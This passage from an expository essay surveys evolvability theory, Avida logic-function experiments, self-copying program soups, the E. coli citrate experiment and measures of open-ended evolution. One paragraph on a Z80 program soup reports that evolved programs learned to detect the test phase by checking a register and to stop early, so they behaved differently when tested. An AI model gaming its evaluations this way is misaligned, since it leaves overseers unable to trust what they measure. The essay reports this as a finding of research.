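Every wrong rule, including the four that the table leaves out, agrees with the ideal on exactly half the inputs. "Bit 1 only" needs just one more bit to be correct, but it scores no better than the others. The landscape is therefore flat except at the correct rule, which alone scores higher. The same holds for any number of bits, because a wrong rule and the ideal always differ in at least one bit that only one of them uses. Flipping that bit always turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, so the inputs pair off and the two rules agree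 on half of them.

A learner that can look at individual examples can easily solve this problem. The inputs 100, 010 and 001 produce 1, 0 and 1, which identifies bits 1 and 3. For longer strings, the learner can treat the examples as linear equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination, as Reyzin notes.

Evolving organisms need not use parity rules, and another kind of rule might pick up a partial signal, but its correlations with the parity functions are limited in total. The majority rule for three bits, for instance, agrees with "bit 1 only" on six inputs out of eight, a correlation of ½. By Parseval's identity, which Feldman (2011) uses to show this limit in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, the squares of a rule's correlations with all 2^*n* parity functions add up to at most 1. The majority rule has a correlation of ½ with each of the three single-bit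 parities and −½ with the parity of all three. The squares of these four correlations already add up to 1, so its correlation with each of the other four parities is zero.

Therefore, no rule can have a correlation of τ or more with more than 1/τ² parity functions. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ parity functions. If a population can detect correlations as small as 0.001, each variant can have a detectable correlation with at most a million of these functions, so covering them all takes more than 10²⁴ variants. A better representation would not help, because the limit applies to every possible rule.

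Valiant accepts that parity may look biologically unnatural, and regards this as a prediction of the theory. Decision trees are more ordinary functions, but as a class they are not evolvable either. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Reyzin shows that a tree with *n* − 1 questions can contain a parity of log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 inputs, this can be a parity of any ten, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose them.

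Other learning methods share this limit. Reyzin lists many standard methods that have versions based on statistical queries, including a noisy form of gradient descent, and these versions have the same difficulty with parity. Gaussian elimination is one of the few exceptions.

### Building in layers

These results concern a single stage of evolution towards a single ideal function. Valiant points out that complexity can build up over several stages, because a rule that evolved in one stage can serve as an input in the next.

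Rewarding intermediate rules can greatly reduce the number of variants needed to find even a parity function. Suppose the ideal function is the parity of 50 bits out of 100, but the environment first rewards the parity of two of those bits, then three, and so on. There are 4,950 pairs to try in the first stage. Each later stage adds one bit to a rule that already works, so it has at most 98 possibilities. The whole sequence takes fewer than 9,000 variants. This does not contradict the theorem, because the environment provides extra information by rewarding each intermediate rule. Valiant calls such a sequence "evolvable target pursuit" and suggests that it may explain why organisms are modular, because if each stage can produce only simple functions, complex organisms have to consist of many small parts.

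### How the score changes what can evolve

Valiant's proof for conjunctions assumes that all combinations of conditions are equally likely. Feldman proved that, under Valiant's right-or-wrong score, no mutation procedure for conjunctions works in every environment.

His proof changes how often each combination of conditions occurs by at most a factor of three, which is enough to hide the slope. For example, a conjunction of 30 conditions is no longer correlated with the parity of any group of one to ten conditions, so small parts of the rule give no sign of being right. The barrier applies to populations that have to get ever closer to perfection, but they can still do noticeably better than chance.

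The result changes if the score depends on how wrong a response is. Feldman notes that a cell can vary how much of a protein it makes. He therefore lets responses take any value between −1 and 1, and penalises the squared distance from the best response. He proves that conjunctions can evolve in any environment with this score. Linear threshold functions, which add up weighted inputs and respond if the total is high enough, can too, provided that the total is never too close to the threshold. Each mutation adds or subtracts a small multiple of one input. Until performance is good enough, at least one such mutation improves it.

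| Ideal functions | Environment | Right-or-wrong score | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | all combinations equally likely | evolvable | evolvable |
| Conjunctions | any | not evolvable | evolvable |
| Linear threshold functions with a clear margin | any | not evolvable | evolvable |
| Parity functions | all combinations equally likely | not evolvable | not evolvable |

*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) proves a more general result. If the environment is fixed and the score uses squared error, every class learnable from statistical queries of any kind can evolve without performance ever dropping. The general construction for the right-or-wrong score, by contrast, relies on selection tolerating small losses in performance. For an engineer, this means that scoring how far a design falls short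 can make a problem feasible when scoring only success or failure cannot.

Few experiments have tested the theory. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, ran Valiant's process on functions of 5 to 50 bits. Simple conjunctions evolved and parity functions did not, as the theory predicts. Success also depended on the distribution of inputs, and neutral mutations helped populations leave plateaus. However, the simulation counted any performance above 0.95 as success. A conjunction of six or more conditions is true for at most one input in 64, so a rule that almost always answers "no" scores about 0.97 without learning anything about which conditions matter. This makes the results for longer conjunctions hard to interpret, and it may be why Fidalgo and Ye found a sharp drop in performance at the intermediate size of ten bits.

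### What recombination adds

Organisms in Valiant's model reproduce asexually. Reyzin describes an extension by Varun Kanade in which pairs of organisms produce offspring by recombination. Kanade linked this to a learner with many processors that make correlational queries at the same time. If such a learner needs *T* rounds of queries, evolution with recombination needs on the order of *T* log²(*n*/ε) generations. A single processor could make the same queries one after another, so recombination speeds up evolution but does not enlarge the set of evolvable functions, which still excludes parity.

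In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay calculated how large the speed gain can be. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives.

Take mutation alone first, starting from identical parents with a fraction *f* of their positions right. A random flip then lowers fitness by 2*f* − 1 on average. If each copy has μ flips on average, the fitness of the copies has a standard deviation of about √μ, and the better half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The gain in one generation is therefore about

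0.8√μ − (2*f* − 1)μ

More mutation produces more variation for selection to act on but also does more damage. At the best mutation rate, the gain per generation is 0.16/(2*f* − 1) positions, where *f* is the fraction of positions that are already correct. When three-quarters are correct, this is about a third of a position. The gain does not depend on genome length.

Recombination produces variety without the damage mutation does, because a child that takes each position from one parent or the other is on average as fit as its parents. The spread in fitness also grows with the genome, in proportion to √*G*. If a fraction *f* of the *G* positions are right, the gain is about 0.62√(*Gf*(1 − *f*)) correct positions per generation, or 27 for a genome of 10,000 positions that is three-quarters right. Getting a genome of that size from half right to all right takes about 250 generations, compared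 with roughly 16,000 for mutation alone.

The difference arises because every birth is a separate trial. Without sex, two improvements that arise in different lineages compete until one is lost, whereas sex allows a descendant to have both. MacKay's model is close to the best case for recombination, since each position contributes to fitness independently and the population is large enough not to lose correct positions by chance. When improvements depend on particular combinations of genes, recombination can also break up those combinations.

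Population geneticists have studied the rate of learning through the cost of selection, which is the number of deaths or missed births needed for one variant to replace another. Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that selection adds about 0.29 bits of information per generation, or around 10⁸ bits in the lineage leading to higher organisms since the start of the Cambrian. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik showed in *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution* (2022) that a population gains information no faster than its size multiplied by the cost of selection. This limit holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination. They also found that keeping one gene fixed in a particular state requires much more selection than spreading the same bit of information thinly over many genes.

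The limits on gain per generation are low, and running the same algorithm on a faster machine does not raise them, because it only produces more generations per second. Recombination and larger populations can increase the gain per generation, at least when improvements combine well.

### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates, if repeated tests of the same candidate don't count. By this measure, an evolutionary algorithm is no better than random guessing, or than an algorithm designed to move towards worse candidates.

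For example, suppose there are four candidates, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each is either good or bad. That gives 16 possible fitness functions. Candidate 00 is good in eight of them. Its neighbour 01 is good in four of those eight, and so is the more distant 11. Finding out that 00 is good therefore doesn't help a search algorithm choose where to look next, and the same is true after any other test.

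In *No Free Lunch* (2002), William Dembski used the theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution. He argued that if evolution does no better than blind search on average, its success on a particular problem means that the fitness function already contained the necessary information, which must have come from somewhere. Wolpert rejected this use of the theorem. He found Dembski's argument too imprecise to assess, and pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed fitness function, whereas organisms evolve in response to each other.

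Real problems are not a random sample of all possible functions. In almost all of those functions, a candidate's fitness has nothing to do with the fitness of its neighbours. With 20-bit candidates and independent random scores, each candidate has one chance in 21 of beating all 20 neighbours, so there are about 50,000 local peaks. Physical problems are rarely like that. If an engineer makes one arm of an antenna slightly longer, the antenna will usually work about as well as before.

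A set of functions doesn't need much structure to fall outside the theorem. One example is the family of functions that score a string by how many bits it shares with a hidden target, with one function for each of the 2^*n* possible targets. Averaged equally over all of them, the (1+1) algorithm is as fast as it is on OneMax, because it behaves the same way whatever the target. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that algorithms are all equal on a set of functions only if the set is closed under shuffling, meaning that rearranging the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. This family isn't closed, because shuffling the scores can give a function whose scores no longer rise as strings get closer to a target.

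Dembski was right that selection needs a suitable fitness function, but "suitable" means only that similar candidates tend to have similar fitness. Which candidates count as similar depends on what a single mutation can do, and so on how candidates are represented.

### How much the encoding contributes

Martin and colleagues measured this for Dawkins's biomorphs. They checked all 46 million combinations, within a limited range, of the nine numbers that define a figure, and found about 9.8 million distinguishable figures. About 9 million of these come from only two combinations each, while the most common each come from more than a million. Complex figures are always rare.

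Neighbouring combinations also produce much more similar figures than they would by chance. In a simplified version of the model, a figure with two stages of growth comes from 33,614 combinations, or 0.07% of the total. A mutation leaves this figure unchanged five times out of nine, because several of the nine numbers have no effect when growth stops early. If combinations were assigned to figures at random, this would happen only about 0.07% of the time. The no-free-lunch average leaves out this kind of structure, which allows a drifting population to reach figures that were not next to its starting point.

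The encoding also explains why the fitter of the two improved figures usually lost in the group's simulations. A mutation of the original figure produced the less fit one about 1% of the time and the fitter one about 0.02% of the time. With a population of 500 and the mutation rate they used, the less fit figure should appear about once every 230 generations and the fitter one about once every 11,700. Increasing the fitter figure's advantage would not make it appear sooner, but would make it more likely to spread once it appeared. By Kimura's formula, a figure's chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its advantage when that advantage is small, so a figure that arises fifty times less often needs about fifty times the advantage to have an even chance of taking over first.

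Martin and colleagues designed this test to show the effect clearly. All other figures were lethal, and no single mutation led from the less fit figure to the fitter one, so a population that evolved the less fit figure was stuck there. They note that most of the figures Dawkins chose for his book are complex ones that probably come from about two combinations each. Among figures that are all equally rare, the encoding creates no strong bias, and selection has more influence over which of them evolves.

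The theory indicates what selection, the encoding and the environment's rewards each contribute to evolution's success, though it does not quantify their shares. On OneMax, the encoding and the score provide a perfect slope, which selection uses and random guessing does not. If the scores are shuffled among the strings, the same selection rule is no better than guessing. Selection therefore accounts for most of evolution's speed where there is a slope to follow, but whether there is a slope depends on the encoding and on what the environment rewards. The encoding cannot always supply one. No representation makes parity evolvable in a single stage, but rewarding intermediate rules can provide the slope it lacks.

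For an engineer, this makes the representation and the evaluator at least as important as the selection rule. These parts are less clearly separated in nature because the representation itself evolved.

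## Experiments with self-copying programs and with bacteria

We can use learning theory to identify functions that selection could reach if the environment rewarded useful intermediate steps, but not to predict whether a particular population would find those steps. Experimenters have studied this in self-copying programs and in bacteria, which reproduce so quickly that thousands of generations fit into one experiment.

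The best-known early world of self-copying programs is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote one program that could copy itself and let its mutated descendants compete for processor time and memory. Nobody scored the programs, and short parasitic programs soon evolved that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Avida works similarly but gives extra processor time to programs that perform certain calculations, so experimenters can choose which abilities bring an advantage.

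### How Avida programs evolved a complex function

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test Darwin's account of how complex organs evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying took 15 of the instructions, and the other 35 were blanks that mutation could turn into something useful. When this program copied itself, the copy had 0.225 mutations on average. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour on a grid, so programs that copied themselves faster took over more of the grid.

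A program could get more processor time by performing logic functions on two 32-bit strings. EQU, short for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree. If they begin 1100 and 1010, EQU's output begins 1001. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs logic, and it computes NAND, which outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build all the other functions by combining NANDs and moving intermediate results to the right places.

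| Functions | NAND operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program earned each reward once, and only if all 32 bits of its output were right. The shortest program for EQU that the group could write had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, in runs that lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The group then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. These populations had more chances to evolve it because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, producing 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first set. A true success rate of up to about 6% could still give 0 in 50, but that is far below the 46% seen in the first set.

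No particular simple function was essential. The group tried 36 environments that each left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 34% of the populations overall. However, the immediate parents of the first EQU programs always performed several simpler functions already, from four to all eight.

In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first EQU program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. But 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions, and a single mutation had completed the set. As with the typist whose letters count only in blocks, the difficulty depends on how many instructions have to be right together, and the rewards for simpler functions kept that number small.

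This result refutes a common argument against evolution, that a system cannot have evolved gradually if removing any one of its parts stops it from working. The EQU program is such a system, and the group had a complete record of its ancestors. Because the argument claims that gradual evolution of such a system is impossible, one counterexample is enough to disprove it, even one from a computer.

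### Harmful mutations on the way

The line of descent that led to this program had 111 steps, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered it by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half. One of those two came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and only two individuals ever had the resulting genotype.

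Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had only followed it by chance. When they reversed the mutation in the EQU program, EQU disappeared, so the function did depend on the mutation. Under the rewards in the table, the harmful mutation halved the program's processor time by removing NAND. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied processor time by 32, but removed AND, which divided it by 4. Together, the two mutations left the program with about four times as much processor time as before.

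In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of these EQU depended on that harmful mutation. The (1+1) algorithm would have discarded the harmful intermediate, so it could have evolved EQU only by making both mutations in the same copy. But in an Avida population, a poor program can survive long enough to leave a few offspring.

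Sixteen mutations to the ancestor could have produced a program that performs EQU, but the actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps to reach one.

### Did the experimenters build the staircase?

Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simple functions that lead to a complex one. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. It doesn't show that natural environments often reward a suitable series of simpler features, because they chose the nine functions themselves and made the reward double with each extra NAND operation.

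Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, removed this rising scale. Their programs, called hosts, could all obtain the same resource by performing any of the nine functions. Performing EQU brought a host no more than performing NOT, the only function the first hosts could perform. The group added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

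EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Complexity still rose slightly in the populations without parasites. A host that performed no function could not reproduce, so random changes in a population could hardly lead to anything except more complex functions.

Parasites made complexity useful because a host could escape them by switching to a function they did not perform. The parasites kept the functions that had let them infect earlier hosts, so hosts could not keep escaping by alternating between two easy ones. By the later stages, parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed one. Hosts could then escape only by evolving harder functions.

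Several further experiments support this explanation:

- When the group repeatedly matched a single host mutant against a single parasite mutant, so that neither side had a varied population, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.
- When the group started with hosts that already performed EQU, complexity fell at first, as hosts escaped to simpler functions. It then levelled off at about the same height as in populations that had started from NOT.
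- When the group froze the mix of parasites at its state halfway through an earlier run, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites but less complex than with parasites that could respond to them.
- When the group replayed the changing mix of parasites from an earlier run, which the new hosts could not influence, the result was again in between.

The replay is weaker evidence than the frozen mix. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replay runs, compared with 12 of the original ones, so some of the shortfall may come from runs with no parasites left. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in only 3 of the 49 runs with the frozen mix.

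Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Selection had thus made the programs easier to improve, which programmers have to do themselves in most evolutionary algorithms.

This answers part of the objection, because the pressure towards complexity came from other evolving programs and nobody had to rank the functions by difficulty. But the experimenters still made each of the nine functions a way to feed, so hosts with intermediate functions could survive. They also wrote the rule that tied infection to those functions. In the earlier control, the simpler functions brought no benefit. A harder test would be to keep the parasites and make the simpler functions useless.

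Both experiments show that variation, selection and inheritance are enough to build a function that needs a few dozen cooperating instructions, if simpler functions are also useful. They also depend on a well-chosen language. Avida's jump instructions search for a matching pattern in the program instead of a numbered position, so an inserted instruction does not send every later jump to the wrong place. Richard Friedberg's 1958 programs lacked a representation suited to gradual change, and they stopped improving. Because EQU is the most complex function on Avida's list, these runs can't show whether the same process would build something much larger or stop producing anything new.

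### Whether copying can arise by itself

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program written by a person. A stricter test of sufficiency starts without one. In the 1950s, Nils Barricelli saw self-copying patterns form among interacting numbers, and John Koza later found self-replicating programs by random search. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) ran this stricter test in *Computational Life*, using large populations of random programs.

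The main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. In each round, a computer joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and two of these copied a byte from one place to another. There was no fitness function, but in 40% of runs self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

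Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs was the main cause of the takeovers. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and only 3 of 1,000 soups had one within the first 128 rounds, so few could have contained a successful self-copier from the start. But the group detected self-copiers by measuring how much the soup's contents could be compressed, and this measure changes only when one program is already common.

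Some of the same researchers later built a test for individual programs. It runs a program with random partners for several rounds and checks whether most of its bytes are copied reliably. With this test, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, measured how many programs each method has to try before the first self-copier appears:

| How the programs arise | Average number tested |
|---|---|
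| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the soup writes before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Random sampling therefore beats the soup if someone chooses the bytes well. The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of a program and its partner, so a program can use it to put its copy in the right place. Two simple choices by a person who knew what a self-copier needs made the random search about 300 times faster.

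The comparison is less one-sided when random mutation, like the soup, changes only a few bytes at a time. If each byte has a 1% chance of changing per round and all new values are equally likely, the search takes 440 million programs, far more than the soup takes. If half of the new bytes are instructions, the search takes 4.1 million, slightly fewer than the soup.

Knierim and colleagues also found that self-copiers still appeared when programs were blocked from assembling longer pieces from several earlier copies, although the self-copiers then failed to take over. So the first self-copier does not seem to depend on gradual assembly. Interaction matters afterwards, because a program can spread only by overwriting others, and natural selection can begin only once programs spread this way.

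Whether self-copiers emerge also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them emerge in versions of the language Forth and in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They saw none in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump. Its shortest known self-copier was 60 bytes long, and even a variant that allowed one of about 25 bytes produced none in billions of steps. When the researchers inserted a handwritten self-copier, it often took over quickly, so selection could work in this language once a self-copier existed.

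All these programs also start with a great advantage over the first living things. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the soup relies on a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions. A program has to copy only its own text, while a cell must also build the machinery that reads its genes. The soup experiments therefore provide little evidence about how hard it was for life to begin.

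### Copying and problem solving together

The first soups had no problem to solve beyond copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a mathematical task in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs among 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to compute, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three inputs. A program that passed was up to about three times as likely to interact as one that failed. The system never copied a program, so a correct solution could spread only if the program also evolved a way to copy itself.

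The first common self-copiers used a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. The chain filled the whole program, and as these copiers spread, the number of solved problems fell. A design that used the Z80's block-copy instruction later replaced them. It needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and it also tolerated mutations better. This design eventually spread even when there was no problem to solve, but the problems made it spread faster.

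In some runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and during reproduction. The system penalised running time during the test. One of the processor's registers was nearly always non-zero during the test but always zero during interactions, and some programs evolved an instruction that checked this register and stopped them early when tested.

Programs evolved to solve the hardest polynomials only by building on solutions to easier ones. When 5% of pairings could cross between grids, programs that had solved simple polynomials spread into grids with harder ones and gave evolution a better starting point. For comparison, Cicala and colleagues gave whole populations a single polynomial each, so that 32 times as many programs worked on each problem. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 problems, all among the simplest. Scoring programs by how close their answers came to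 the correct ones did not help.

That last result qualifies what the theory of evolvability implies about graded scores. A graded score helps only if small changes to the program can improve the score, and a program whose answers are nearly right may still need a completely different loop. The easier polynomials worked better because their solutions contained code that solutions to the harder ones could use. Here too the researchers supplied the intermediate problems, but they did not set the order in which solutions moved between the grids.

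Programs solved problems less often when they also had to evolve the ability to copy themselves. Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system did the copying perfectly, as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm does. Success on quadratic polynomials rose from 50–60% of runs to more than 96% on average, and success on cubic ones rose from 4–7% to 21–31%. For an engineer who wants solutions, this favours the short program in which the computer makes the copies.

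### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Richard Lenski also started the best-known evolution experiment with living organisms, the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). In 1988 he founded twelve populations from the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day the experiment runs, researchers move a sample of each population into fresh liquid. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. A 1950 recipe included the citrate for another purpose, and later laboratories left it in. Lenski explains in *Evolution of Novelty*, on the LTEE website, that he wanted the environment to be as simple as possible to limit the opportunities for new functions.

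After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, a mutant that could use citrate appeared in one population. By generation 33,000, its descendants dominated the population, which grew several times larger. The other eleven populations had not evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The new ability began when a mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The first mutants used only a little of the citrate. A later mutation turned on another transport gene, which let their descendants use all of it.

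Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from samples frozen over the years to test whether the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations. It evolved again in a few of these replays, but only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, reports that it did not appear in any of 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain. The outcome was therefore contingent, meaning that it depended on earlier events that might not have happened.

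In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested the expectation that those earlier mutations had made citrate use more valuable. They inserted the activated gene into bacteria from different generations. It gave an advantage of 2.2–2.4% in the strain where the ability first evolved, and probably about 1% in the original ancestor, although that is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. The gene was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from before citrate use evolved, and it reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

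Leon and colleagues conclude that citrate use was possible for the bacteria at the start, but that mutations improving growth on glucose gave a larger advantage and would have outcompeted it. Some of those mutations then made the first step towards citrate use harmful. That step could succeed only after further mutations had made it beneficial again and competition from other mutations had slowed enough for a mutant with a small advantage to survive.

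The first Avida program to perform NOT received twice the processor time of its neighbours, whereas the first bacterium to use citrate grew only about 2% better. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of spreading, even without competition from other mutants. Avida shows that a series of rewarded steps can lead to a complex function, but its large rewards make those steps much easier than the bacterium's first step to using citrate.

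Biologists disagree about how much they can infer about contingency from the citrate result. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the impression that the ability to use citrate depends on a rare history. Their laboratory had produced citrate-using *E. coli* far more quickly by selecting for the ability directly, much as chemists do when they breed enzymes for a particular reaction. The two findings are compatible because the same mutation can be a rare accident in one environment and an expected outcome in another. A slight ability to use citrate greatly helps a cell with little else to eat but barely helps one that is competing for glucose.

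Most outcomes in such experiments are more repeatable. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many of these experiments and finds that initially identical populations kept in the same conditions usually improve in similar ways. The genes behind the improvement vary more, and outcomes diverge more when the founding populations have evolved separately for longer.

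### Replaying an evolutionary algorithm

A computer can save every generation of a run, so researchers can replay an evolutionary algorithm much more thoroughly than a bacterial population. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved programs to label numbers as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. They ran 1,000 populations of 500 programs for 200 generations each. Three populations produced a correct program, while more than half got stuck at a best score of exactly 75%.

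Ferguson and Lalejini then restarted each of the three successful populations 100 times from every generation up to its solution. The share that succeeded from each generation shows how likely success was at that point.

In one population, the best score reached 75% at generation 28, but the chance of success barely changed. At generation 39, the chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed the same. The population's main line of descent had no mutation in that generation, so the cause must have been elsewhere in the population. In another population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% when the best score improved by one percentage point. In the third, the best score improved while the chance of success fell, until a late change produced the solution.

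Three populations on one problem can't show how common such jumps are, and Ferguson and Lalejini chose these three because they succeeded. But harmful changes have had similar effects elsewhere. Ferguson and Lalejini describe an Avida experiment in which one harmful mutation, 26 steps before a form of learning appeared, raised the chance of evolving it by 64 percentage points.

The fitness function therefore shows a designer how good the current candidates are, but not how likely the search is to succeed. Two populations with the same best score can have very different prospects. Replays reveal the difference only afterwards and take far more computation than the original run. Ferguson and Lalejini needed more than 36,000 restarts to study three populations. A designer who just wants a solution can run the search again from the beginning, which takes about 330 attempts on average at a success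 rate of 0.3%.

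## Whether artificial evolution keeps producing new things

Simulated evolution tends to stall, whereas life on Earth has produced new forms for some four billion years. An Avida population that performs all nine logic functions has no further rewards to discover. Tierra has no list of rewarded functions, yet *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports that each run eventually reached a state in which only neutral variants appeared.

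In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), Tim Taylor concludes from such results that self-reproduction, heritable mutation and selection are not enough to explain the continuing growth of diversity and complexity in nature. If so, the few lines of code that reproduce natural selection leave out something that life has. The rival explanation for these results is that the simulations have been too small and too short.

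### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new organisms instead of settling into a stable state. Novelty alone is too weak a standard, because a population selected for longer strings of bits can produce a new adaptation every time its strings grow without producing anything interesting. Some researchers therefore also require the most complex organisms to become more complex. Others leave complexity out of the definition so they can ask whether open-ended evolution increases it.

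Taylor and colleagues summarise a 2015 workshop where artificial-life researchers decided there are several kinds of open-endedness. One of the most demanding is a continuing series of major transitions, in which organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger organism, as cells did in animals.

No finite system can keep producing new things forever. A deterministic program with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* states, so it must eventually repeat itself. Major transitions also run out, because each one leaves fewer and larger individuals. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) therefore compares a system with an equivalent one isolated from outside influence. The system counts as open-ended if it goes longer without repeating than the isolated one would be expected to, and follows a course that isolated systems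 never follow.

Open-endedness has no generally accepted definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reports that there is still no rigorous one, and proposes calling a system open-ended if a learner can keep acquiring useful information about its environment and improving as a result.

### Measuring it

The oldest measures in regular use are evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced in the 1990s. The researcher chooses a type of component, such as genes or species, and records how long each component lasts. Useful components should last longer than useless ones, but some last by luck. To estimate how long components would last by luck alone, the researcher also runs a "shadow" population in which random choice replaces selection.

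Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep proving useful and either the number of components or their average accumulated activity grows without limit. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still considers this the best test available, although few researchers use it.

The test has a loophole, because if selection preserves a component unchanged, its activity grows forever even though nothing new is happening. Channon (2001) reported in *Passing the ALife Test* that his Geb was the first artificial system to pass, and went on to look for weaknesses in the test. He later made it stricter by using median activity instead of the mean and by repeatedly resetting the shadow population to match the real one.

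The MODES toolbox, which Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, developed, replaces the single verdict with four measurements. It first discards every component that has no descendants after a set number of generations. From the rest it calculates:

- **change**, the number of components that were absent from the previous sample;
- **novelty**, the number that were absent from all previous samples;
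- **complexity**, the largest number of positions in any one genome that contribute to fitness;
- **ecology**, the diversity of the population, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each component's share. Four equally common types score 2, and a single type scores 0.

| System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the fossil record | activity statistics | unbounded |
| Geb | original and stricter activity statistics | unbounded |
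| Pichler's computational ecosystem | original activity statistics | unbounded |
| Evita, a system similar to Tierra | activity statistics | diversity bounded |
| Avida with nine rewarded functions | MODES | novelty slowly falls, complexity keeps rising |
| Avida with no rewarded functions | MODES | novelty slowly falls, complexity rises, drops and levels off |

Geb's pass is hard to interpret because the statistics show that new genes keep proving useful, but not what they are useful for. Geb's agents, controlled by evolved neural networks, move around a two-dimensional world, and their interactions determine which of them reproduce. Observers have seen them follow, fight, flee from and mimic each other, but the behaviour becomes harder to identify as evolution proceeds.

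Both methods can also miss new kinds of entity. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out that researchers can collect statistics only on the kinds they specified in advance. A researcher who counts genes, for example, could miss the moment when groups of organisms become individuals.

### Dropping the objective

One proposed remedy is to stop rewarding progress towards a goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. An ordinary fitness function scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished, which favoured robots that drove into dead ends near the exit. Novelty search instead scored each robot by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots, past and present. Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs. The ordinary fitness function solved it in 3, about as many as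 random selection, which solved it in 4.

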